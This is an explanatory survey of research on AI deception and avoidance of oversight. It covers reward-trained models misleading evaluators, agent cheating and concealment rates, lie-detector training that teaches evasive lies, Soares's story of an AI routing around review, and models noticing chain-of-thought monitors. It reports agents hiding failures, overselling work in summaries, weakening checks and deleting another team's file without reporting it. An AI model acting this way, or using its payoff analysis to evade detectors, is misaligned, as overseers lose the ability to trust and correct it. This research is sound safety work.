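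For the question task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of such answers that people made without a time limit and one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

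They then had people judge attempts from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The readers had the whole passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, or perhaps 3,700 words. Reading that would take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so in practice they too saw only part of what they were judging.

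| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong attempts accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct attempts barely changed. For the last column, Wen and colleagues counted only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes each time, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

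The strongest evidence that the reward caused this comes from another training run, in which Wen and colleagues rewarded answers that were actually correct. That model got more answers right, and when it was wrong, it misled people far less often.

Training made the models' mistakes harder to spot. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error easy to notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model began to write tangled code with fewer functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Wrong programs could pass all of those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had an error that was easier to find.

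This can happen even when the model doesn't know its answer is wrong. A small model may choose the wrong answer because it misread the passage, and training will still strengthen whichever argument for that answer persuades people best. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. This fits Smith and colleagues' warning that a detector built for one kind of deception may miss another, though a failed probe is weak evidence about what a model represents.

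The results also come from models that are now old and very small, and from people working under time limits. In the programming task, an automatic rule gave the reward, so people were involved only in the judging. Better evaluators might be harder to mislead, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, but more capable models might also be better at misleading them.

### How often agents cheat

Much of the newer evidence concerns agents that carry out whole tasks, and most of it counts cheating rather than concealment. A coding agent that deletes a test it was supposed to fix has cheated, but it has concealed nothing if it tells its user. The agent that hides a failed CUDA installation has concealed something without needing a forbidden shortcut. An agent that cheats in 2% of its runs and never tells its users may mislead them more often than one that cheats in 10% and always tells them.

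*Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* (2025) describes training models on five games with deliberate flaws, such as in how the model evaluated its own work. The models consistently learned to exploit the flaws, at the expense of correctness or safety, and carried the strategies over to new tasks. Despite the title, a model can exploit a flaw for reward without giving anyone a false belief.

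The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) lists the share of runs in which deployed models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further rates from the same tests: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little because the uncertainty is wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its range was 1.2% to 7.8%.

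Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent broke a boundary by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report, which left that team uninformed. A single percentage for cheating cannot show how often agents both break a boundary and fail to report it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) describes tests in which models had to hack into a simulated system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of characters. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

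Some of this cheating was conspicuous. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model tried to get into the testing system by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

Other tests have found more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks. When the models were not warned against cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of their successful attempts. The strictest warning, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. The warnings had singled out web searches, so the models may have been avoiding what the instructions named rather than choosing less visible methods.

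A low measured cheating rate can result from concealment. If agents cheat in 10% of runs and the tester catches 90% of those cases, the measured rate is 9%. If the agents become harder to catch and the tester finds only 10% of cases, the measured rate falls to 1%, even though they cheat just as often. AISI treats its figures as a lower bound because its monitor may miss cases. There is no sign that GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate comes from better concealment, but the rate alone cannot rule that out.

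### How often agents conceal

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they mentioned the action, they often presented it as allowed. AISI thinks some of this may be misunderstanding and does not take cheating to imply an intention to deceive. But whether a model misunderstands or lies, someone who relies on its answers may not learn that it cheated.

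*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, gives more direct figures. Zhang used a language model to look for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and monitor evasion, where it weakens checks or reviews without the user's permission. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In a public collection of sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% severe monitor evasion. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%.

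In one session, an agent updating a set of tests removed one it could not get to work. It noted the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary it reported the tests as converted, with a green tick. A user who read only the summary would have overestimated the work, as Lang and colleagues' evaluator does. The agent may have learned in training that tidy summaries earn approval, but one session can't establish that. To test this, researchers would need a comparison like Wen and colleagues' additional run, in which the same model learns from what happened rather than from what an evaluator saw.

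The wide gap between the two collections also suggests that no single rate applies everywhere. The collections differ in users, tasks and models. Zhang warns against comparing models because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources, including tests of AI models. In 25 of them, an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the collection can include only incidents that somebody discovered, so it would probably omit any agent that had erased the evidence.

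## How penalties for being caught shape behaviour

The owner who scores each room from the corridor could also lift a few rugs every morning and deduct points for any dust underneath. Whether this stops the robot from hiding dust depends on how the owner chooses the rugs. If the choice is random, the robot can't lower its chance of losing points by rearranging the dust under a rug, and a large enough deduction makes cleaning a better strategy than hiding dust. If the owner lifts only the rugs that look lumpy, the robot can also protect its score by spreading the dust more thinly.

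### When a lie pays

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up a similar choice for language models that answer questions. A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, a lie that the detector misses gets 2, and a lie that it catches gets −1. The undetected lie gets the most because Cundy and Gleave assume that people tend to prefer a lie when they don't notice it.

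If the detector catches a share d of all lies, a lie earns on average

(1 − d) × 2 + d × (−1) = 2 − 3d

A lie earns 2 − 3d on average, where d is the share of lies the detector catches, and telling the truth earns 1. Lying therefore earns more only when d is below one third. If the detector catches half of all lies, the average lie earns 0.5, and a model would do better to tell the truth.

More generally, if an undetected lie earns U, the truth T and a detected lie C, lying pays when

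d < (U − T) / (U − C)

Changing C from −1 to −8 lowers the threshold from 33% to 10%. A harsher penalty can therefore make up for a weaker detector, but only if the model can't change d. Suppose it can tell careless lies, which the detector catches half the time, or careful ones, which it catches 5% of the time. When C is −1, a careless lie earns 0.5 on average and a careful one 1.85. When C is −8, they earn −3 and 1.5. The careful lie still earns more than the truth, and its advantage over the careless one has more than tripled. C would have to fall below −18 for the careful lie to earn less than the truth, and no penalty deters a lie that the detector never catches.

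### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave wanted to find out what happens when a model can change its own risk of being caught. They used other AI models to write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 questions, each with background facts for the assistant, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. They count an answer as deceptive if it directly contradicts the background facts. In one example, an internal log records that a company's app recommended unsuitable content to under-age users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive answer denies it.

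The lie detector was a simple classifier trained on 5% of the pairs. It read the activity in a middle layer of the original language model while that model processed an answer. Lowering the detector's threshold made it catch more lies but also flag more truthful answers. Across thresholds, its detection rate ranged from about 35%, with almost no false alarms, to over 99%, with false alarms on more than 10% of truthful answers.

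For 90% of the pairs, Cundy and Gleave then simulated people choosing the better answer. If the detector missed a lie, a cheap rater judged it and usually preferred it to the truth. If the detector flagged the lie, a more expensive and careful rater reviewed it and usually preferred the truth. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used GRPO to train a language model to earn high scores from it. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the fixed pairs without a reward model. Most of their experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

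Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detection rate was below about 75%. One lied in 93% of its answers at a detection rate of 57%, while another lied in 8% at a rate of 95%. A model trained with DPO at a detection rate of 82% lied in 15% of its answers. The GRPO threshold is approximate, since Cundy and Gleave also put it at about 70% in one place and about 60% in another.

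### Why the switch comes so far above one third

If the trained model's lies had been as likely to be detected as the lies in the data, it should have told the truth at any detection rate above 33%. The raters' choices could in principle explain some of the gap, because the model never receives the three rewards directly. The simulated raters follow the standard RLHF formula given earlier, with the reliability of their choices set to 1. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so they prefer it 73% of the time. A detected lie earns 2 less than the truth, so they prefer it about 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave's paper prints 5% for the detected lie, but this seems to be an error. A probability of 5% would fit a reward difference of 3, which is the difference between a detected lie and an undetected one. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from their organisation, the research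 non-profit FAR.AI, reports that raters prefer the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time, which agrees with the formula.

Averaged over all pairs, the raters prefer the lie with probability 0.73(1 − d) + 0.12d, where d is the detection rate. This probability falls below one half when d exceeds 38%, or 34% with the printed figure, so the raters' choices barely change the threshold.

| Training run | Average reward for a lie in the data (truth earns 1) | How often raters prefer the lie | Lies after training |
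|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 57% detection | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO, 82% detection | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO, 95% detection | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

In the run with 57% detection, the model lied almost all the time even though lying was a losing strategy on average. It probably learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector misses. A reward model that can distinguish these lies from others will score them above the truth, and GRPO will then push the language model towards them. If the reward model couldn't distinguish them, it would have to score all lies about equally, and at 57% detection it would score them below the truth.

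Several results support this explanation. The trained models' lies almost always escaped the detector used in training. Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model that learned from the three exact rewards instead of the raters' noisy choices. Because it learned more accurately which lies earn a reward of 2, it made lying more common. Models trained with it switched to honesty only above a detection rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model.

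A higher detection rate also leaves the reward model fewer missed lies to learn from. Cundy and Gleave had 58,500 pairs for this stage, so a detector that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900. The more accurate reward model recognised about 55% of the missed lies when the detection rate was 70%, but only about 35% when it was 88%.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that this fully explains the result, because the share of lies in the trained model's answers fell from about 90% to 25% over the same range. But reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Training keeps making a kind of lie more common if it scores even slightly higher than the truth, and rarer if it scores slightly lower. A gradual decline in the reward model's accuracy could therefore cause a sudden change in how often the model lies,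 although the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

Almost all of the lies from the 57% run scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them while raising more false alarms. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) found more generally that a low monitor score does not show that the behaviour has gone.

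The evasion is best described as instrumental stealth. The language model never received the detector's scores, which affected it only through the reward model. Lies that the detector missed became common because they earned more reward. This could happen without the model having any concept of a detector or of what anyone believes about its readings. The answers mislead the user, so they are functionally deceptive, but the experiment does not test whether the model gives them in order to create a false belief.

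### Exploration

GRPO can reinforce lies that are rare at the start because it trains the model on answers the model writes itself. In this experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each question, about 150,000 in all. If one answer in 10,000 were a lie that the detector missed, about 15 such lies would appear during training. Each would receive a higher reward than the truthful answers to the same question, so training would make similar lies more likely.

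DPO trains the model on one fixed pair of answers for each question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The model can learn from this that raters often prefer lies, but it can't try a new lie and see how well it scores. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models on average, and never in more than 65% of their answers.

The way the lie rate changed also suggests that DPO learned something simpler. A model that only copied the raters' overall preference for lies would lie slightly more for each additional percentage point of lies the detector missed. DPO models came much closer to this pattern than GRPO models, whose lie rate changed abruptly. At 57% detection, raters preferred the lie in only 38% of pairs, yet the GRPO model lied in 93% of its answers.

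Both methods started from the same questions, answers and choices, so the difference must come from the methods themselves. Exploration is the most plausible cause, but GRPO also relies on a reward model that generalises to answers nobody has rated. Cundy and Gleave did not vary exploration alone, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers usually add a second penalty to this kind of training, which grows as the model moves away from the one it started as. Its usual purpose is to keep the model's language fluent. The model is trained to maximise

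J = R − βD

where R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed.

In theory, the policy that maximises J multiplies the starting odds between any two answers by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so its odds against the truth are multiplied by e^(1/β). Suppose the starting model tells an undetected lie once in 1,000 answers and otherwise tells the truth. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and undetected lies rise to 96% of answers. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is 7.4, and undetected lies stay below 1%. Real training uses a learned reward model and may stop before it reaches the best policy, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the outcome is to β.

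The experiments show an effect in the same direction. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of lies from a peak of 95% to about 25%. With a detector that caught about 91%, β made much less difference, probably because the reward model had too few missed lies to learn from and already gave the policy little reason to lie.

DPO models lied in fewer than 10% of their answers even when the drift penalty, β, was very small, which Cundy and Gleave take as further evidence that limited exploration keeps DPO honest. But they report this test only for a detection rate of about 90%, where GRPO models were mostly honest too. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether DPO would stay honest with a weaker detector and an equally small penalty.

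The drift penalty can only preserve honesty the starting model already has. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, close to the 25% that remained under the strongest penalty. Cundy and Gleave checked these lies and found that they typically involved harmless matters, or scenarios in which outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie. They also doubt that a strong drift penalty is practical for the most advanced models, since developers now train reasoning models with ever smaller values of β.

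### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave's experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear effect of size. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, extended the work to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models of up to 32 billion. They kept the same rewards but used a variant of GRPO and adjusted β during training so that every model drifted by about the same amount.

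With a detection rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust only at detection rates of 80% or more, and the largest model had a single run at each setting. Size could have had the opposite effect, because although a larger model gives the detector a clearer signal, a larger reward model might also be better at learning which lies the detector misses.

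Even 14% seems high for a detector that catches 99% of lies. This is partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues compared all the models using a fixed, more lenient threshold, so some of these lies would not have passed the detector used in training. At the same threshold, the detector in the 2025 study caught about 80% of the lies in the data.

The improvement with size came from how honest the models were before training. The smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they tend to make things up, and the largest did so less than 20% of the time. This difference offset an effect that should have led larger models to lie more. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models were better at ranking lies the detector missed above honest answers. The improvement therefore doesn't show that larger models are less able to exploit a detector.

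Hollinsworth and colleagues used regression to estimate how much the reward model's preference for missed lies and the starting model's rate of undetected lies each contributed to undetected lying. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, the two contributions did not differ significantly. This is a correlation across runs, and some other factor related to size could affect both. Still, it fits the theory of the drift penalty, in which the final model depends on both the rewards and the starting odds.

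In the newer study, lying also changed more gradually with the detection rate. At a detection rate of 70%, its 8-billion-parameter Llama model lied in 57.5% of answers by the standard of the 2025 study, which had found more than 85%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the difference came mainly from how drift was controlled and from a reward model trained for half as long. The 75% figure is therefore specific to one training set-up, and developers can't treat it as a general safety threshold.

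The 2025 figures may also be too low. Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether answers were deceptive, but the newer one gave it more detailed instructions, which raised one model's figure from 57.5% to 74%. The two sets of instructions led to different verdicts on 33 of that model's answers. A person who checked those answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the newer study's verdict on 28 of them.

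### False alarms

The payoff calculation changes if the detector can also cost a truthful answer its reward. In a cheaper version of the method, nobody reviews the flagged answers, and each one earns −1 even if it is true. If the detector flags a share f of truthful answers, the truth earns 1 − 2f on average, and lying pays when

d < (1 + 2f) / 3

The threshold is still one third when there are no false alarms. It rises to 40% when the detector flags a tenth of truthful answers and to 67% when it flags half of them.

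False alarms become common when the detector's training data differ from the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at a detection rate of 90%, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other data flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest Llama answers and 43% to 67% of honest Qwen answers.

These false alarms did not lead to more lying in the cases tested. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on other data caught 99% of lies but flagged roughly half of honest answers. The cheaper version still produced about as few undetected lies as the standard one, as the formula predicts for a detection rate far above 67%. Cundy and Gleave had earlier seen lying increase in the cheaper version when detection rose above 90%, and suggested that the false alarms might give the reward model extra information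 about the detector. That result was preliminary and depended heavily on one run, and the newer study did not reproduce it.

### Lies that nobody asked for

The detection rates in these experiments are mostly for lies that researchers had asked a model to write. Hollinsworth and colleagues also collected answers from the Llama models themselves, usually after instructing them to deceive. Some answers were deceptive without that instruction, making up 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model.

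The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger one's. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Many of the missed lies were subtle, and some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so not everyone would call them lies. But if the detector caught unprompted lies at these rates during training, they would receive an average reward of 1.73 for the smaller model and 1.94 for the larger one, and a model would benefit from lying even before it had learned any evasion.

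## How general problem-solving can lead a reasoning agent to avoid review

Most of the routes so far depend on many rounds of training or selection. Armstrong's box-pushing robot could plan around the camera before its first move, but only because its model of the grid included the camera. An agent that reasons well might avoid review without modeling a reviewer at all, by treating the effects of review as a technical fault and fixing it.

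Suppose the owner of the office building asks the cleaning robot for a written plan each evening, and reads any long plan before unlocking the doors. The robot knows only that the doors open late after a long plan. If it looks for plans that get it inside sooner, it will write shorter ones and the owner will read fewer of them, even though the robot has never considered whether anyone reads its plans.

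Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, tells a more elaborate story of this kind in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He was answering researchers at large AI companies who had suggested simply training an AI not to be deceptive. That plan had two well-known difficulties. Developers may be able to see an AI's deceptive outputs but not its deceptive thoughts, and training against the thoughts they can see may lead the AI to think in ways they can't read. Soares argues that a deeper problem would remain even if both were solved.

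### A laboratory that starts late

In the story, an AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends lists of experiments to a laboratory, where people carry them out. Its developers have trained it against deception, and this training gave it internal mechanisms that detect and stop deceptive thoughts as they begin. The mechanisms also block it from thinking about whether the operators will review its work, because that counts as the start of a deceptive thought.

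The AI sends experiments to the laboratory in batches because this is efficient, and one list grows longer than any before it. The AI checks the plan by simplifying it and looking for flaws in the simple version, a method that has recently worked well. The simplified plan, "send a very long set of instructions", resembles an earlier case in which long instructions caused faults in a computer. The AI then looks for similar trouble and finds that the laboratory starts work later after a long list, and that the delay grows faster than the list's length. Extrapolating, it estimates a more than 1% chance that the new list will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

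The delay actually comes from people reading the list and deciding whether to discard it. The AI responds as it would to any delay. In one line of reasoning, it tries to fit the same experiments into fewer instructions. In another, it compares past lists with past delays and finds that unfamiliar instructions take longer and that the delays vary with the kind of questions the operators ask that day. This second line of reasoning comes close to the subject of review, so the trained mechanisms shut it down.

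A separate process, which restarts stalled reasoning, treats the shutdown as another fault. When a simple restart fails, the process restates the problem in an abstract format that the AI also uses for strategy games and network routing. The operators become points in a diagram, each with a number showing how carefully that operator tends to check. The trained mechanisms have never worked on problems in this form, so they do not react. A search through the diagram finds a way to send the list with little delay, and therefore little review.

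Every step is ordinary troubleshooting, and the AI takes none of them to mislead anyone. It chose the plan because the plan shortened a delay, so this is instrumental stealth. Soares calls the result deceptive, and it would also count as deceptive under some functional definitions, since the delay is short only because the operators aren't reading the list.

In Soares's story, the AI then translates its solution back into laboratory terms and finds that it makes perfect sense, so it sees no obvious reason for its original reasoning to have stalled. It starts to investigate why it cannot think about certain subjects, which means it is now troubleshooting the safeguard as well as the delay.

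### The missing interruptions

The developers in the story had guarded against this by following the work on safe interruptibility. They did not train the AI to treat a discarded list as a failure, and they kept discarded lists out of its memory, so it had no interruptions to learn from.

But the AI still had the lists that people read and approved in its memory, along with their delays, which were enough to show the trend. The delays also did not count as interruptions in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, because nobody replaced the AI's action with another. The laboratory responded late, and the AI learned from that as it would from any other property of the laboratory.

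Deleting the discarded lists also removed the evidence that would have corrected the extrapolation. Those lists would have shown that a very long list is usually rejected, after which the AI can send another. Without them, nothing in the AI's memory ruled out an almost endless delay. A 1% chance of losing the laboratory for 200 years is an expected loss of two years, whereas a rejected list might mean losing a day. The precaution made the delay look hundreds of times worse than it was. The developers had also trained the AI to accept human interference in some situations and to be very careful about accidents that tie up resources, but as far as the AI could tell, only the second lesson applied.

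Yudkowsky (2017) had already pointed out in *Interruptibility* that methods of this kind change what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so they do nothing about an interruption that it foresees before anyone has ever stopped it. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about such code would have no reason to want to keep it. Neither point contradicts Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, which concern the effect of interruptions on learning, but those proofs are not enough for developers who want an agent to be indifferent to review.

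### What Soares concludes

Soares writes that it is "a fact about the world rather than the AI" that deceiving the operators serves the AI's objectives. A general problem-solver is good at finding useful facts and acting on them, and it can discover this one in many ways. In Soares's story, the AI discovers it starting from a table of delays. He concludes that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts that training could find and remove.

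Developers can train an AI to avoid particular thoughts without much harm to its work, but training it not to look at a stalled problem from another angle would take away much of its usefulness. The AI may also develop this habit slowly, on problems that have nothing to do with review. The habit would then already work well when the AI first applied it to review, so developers might never see a clumsy early attempt to train against. If this is right, success in training deception out of a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one.

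A made-up story cannot show how likely any of this is. Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific, and expects real AI reasoning to be stranger. But he defends the claim that any set of mental tools good enough for hard engineering will combine in some ways its designers did not foresee. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, read a draft and asked why the AI would get past its aversion by such an exotic route instead of a mundane one, which Soares accepted as a fair question. The answer matters because a mundane route would need less ability but would also appear earlier, when the developers had a better chance of noticing it.

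Xu also thought that most people who want a non-deceptive AI plan to train it to report its reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers who thought the penalty alone might plausibly work. He expects training in faithful reporting to run into a similar problem, because an AI may understand its reasoning and still not care about reporting it.

### Could the aversion become a commitment?

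Several readers of the post objected that the AI in the story never had a fair chance to be honest, because it puts all its intelligence into the laboratory work and has honesty only as a reflex. If it also had a strong desire to be open with its operators, and still endorsed that desire after thinking about it, it would use the same skills to look for ways its plans might mislead people, and would count finding one as a success.

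One reader compared this to a business whose owners refuse to break certain rules. Somebody proposes that they describe their problem as a path through a diagram, let a computer find the best path, and hire contractors to carry out whatever it finds. A colleague points out that this is a way around their own rules, and the owners reject the plan unless they can check what the contractors would do. Because the owners care about the purpose of the rules, they do not need a list of forbidden diagrams.

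A commitment not to deceive is hard to train. Developers can penalise only the deceptive thoughts that somebody or something detects, so the training also discourages getting caught. And when an AI reflects on its trained reflexes, it may treat them as obstacles to its other goals. Another reader thought this the more likely outcome, because "invent this device" is a definite target, while "do not mislead anyone" rules out a large and irregular collection of actions. Training can get close to a vague target such as poetry, where small errors are harmless, but a model that is slightly wrong about what counts as misleading could do a great deal of harm.

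Still, two goals that conflict need not end with one defeating the other. Suppose an agent divides its effort between laboratory work, A, and openness, B, and tries to maximise

log A + log B

If A and B are the shares of effort given to laboratory work and openness, the best division is half and half. The logarithm of B falls without limit as B approaches zero, so no amount of laboratory work could compensate for giving up openness entirely. Such an agent would have no reason to remove its commitment to openness. The example proves that an agent like this is possible, but gives no reason to expect that training will produce one.

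The little evidence from language models is old and indirect. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) examined whether the priorities a model learns in training would survive when it steps back from a problem and plans again. Among models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, they found that more capable models stepped back more readily and had less stable preferences. This is some evidence against the hope that commitments become firmer as models improve, but the tests did not measure honesty specifically, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

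Even a sincere commitment to openness would not have been enough in Soares's story, because the AI does not know that the delay is a review. An honest engineer who believes that long orders jam a machine will shorten the orders without meaning to deceive anyone. To act on its commitment, the AI would have to be able to think about its operators, which its training prevents. The reply therefore applies best to a different design, in which the AI can think freely about review and has reason to want it.

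### How much ability the argument needs

A more moderate reply accepts that an AI will deceive people if it has a goal, deception is a good way to achieve it, and nothing prevents the AI from finding and carrying out the plan. But it points out that real systems are limited, so the risk in practice depends on how capable the AI is, how much it would gain from deception, and how many different actions its surroundings allow. An AI that writes code for a small, closed program has fewer opportunities to deceive than one that has to explain to people why a recipe for a protein is safe. On this view, developers might get a lot of useful work from systems too weak for the problem to appear, including help with solving it.

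A rough calculation shows how sharply the risk can change. Suppose each new way of looking at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a way round review that the trained aversion fails to recognise. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. An aversion ten times as reliable would cut the figure for 1,000 attempts to about 10%. Developers could therefore stay ahead as long as their safeguards improved at least as fast as the AI's ability to search. In a real system, though, the attempts would probably not be independent. If the aversion had one general blind spot, such as problems in an abstract format, a single discovery could lead the AI to all the others.

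Recent systems have become more persistent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their environment, whereas a new model built for long tasks often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside those limits. Soares's argument relies on this troubleshooting habit. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), AISI found actions outside the intended scope of a hacking test in 10 of 122 runs. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that the systems had hacked as people had asked them to.

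The severe monitor evasion that Zhang measured was less common in ordinary use. It was rare in public coding sessions and almost absent from Transluce's own. This suggests that avoidance is uncommon and depends heavily on the circumstances, which supports the view that the problem is one of degree. Neither set of figures shows whether an agent weakened a check because it understood the check or because the check was in its way.

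### Would better goals remove the pull?

Soares sees two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could ensure that an AI never combines its habits of thought in a way that reveals the advantage of deception, though he thinks this would take a much deeper understanding of the AI's workings than they have. Or they could build an AI whose goals deception would not serve. Some readers prefer a version of the second approach, in which developers give the AI a specific good goal that includes not misleading its operators, instead of trying to steer it away from every bad thought.

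This would remove much of the pull, because an AI that wants what its operators want also wants them to catch its mistakes. But review still takes time, so even an AI with the right goal has to judge whether it is worth the wait. Let p be the chance that a list contains a serious mistake, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of the delay. If review catches every mistake, it is worth having when

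pL > c

Suppose a mistake would cause a loss equivalent to 10,000 hours of work, and a review would cause a delay of 10 hours. The review is worthwhile whenever the chance that it prevents such a mistake is above 0.1%. If the true chance is 1%, the review saves 100 hours on average and takes 10. An AI that wrongly believes the chance is 0.01% will expect the same review to save only 1 hour and will prefer to avoid it, even though its goal is perfect. For the AI to accept the review, its goal would have to include the review itself, or it would have to be well calibrated about its own mistakes.

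The AI in the story had a different false belief, about how much harm the delay would do. Its developers had deliberately made it cautious about locking up a laboratory, which was a good goal. A note explaining that people read long lists before starting would have removed the 200-year estimate and most of the reason to avoid the delay. The AI would then have known about the review, and its behaviour would have depended on whether it valued being reviewed.

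### An experiment with blocked episodes

*Noticing the Watcher* (2026) reports an experiment on part of this problem, though researchers have not built Soares's laboratory itself. The experiment tested whether language models would discover for themselves that a monitor was reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Earlier work had shown that models may learn to disguise this reasoning if researchers tell them about the monitor or train them to believe in one.

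Each model worked through a series of episodes with a main task and a side task it was supposed to conceal. The researchers told the model that its reasoning was private, but a hidden monitor read it and blocked the episode whenever it found something suspicious. The model could see that it had been blocked but received no explanation.

Some models worked out that their thinking was being observed. The most capable ones became confident of this in up to 19% of episodes, and weaker models did so less often. In rare cases, a model then formed an explicit intention to keep the side task out of its reasoning, but every model that did this wrote openly about the side task in the next episode.

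The failure is not surprising, because a model that needs written reasoning to carry out a side task cannot easily leave the task out of that reasoning. In separate work on whether models can reshape their reasoning to make it harder to monitor, OpenAI also found that current reasoning models struggle to control their reasoning. *Noticing the Watcher* calls the gap between intention and ability reassuring for current use, but warns that monitoring written reasoning may not remain reliable. This seems right, since the gap could close as models gain more control over what they write.

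Because the researchers gave the models a side task to conceal, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model doing ordinary work would start to avoid review without being prompted. The secret task probably also made it easier for the models to guess that there was a monitor. A model that knows it is doing something forbidden has an obvious explanation when somebody stops it, whereas the AI in Soares's story believed that the list it was sending was proper.

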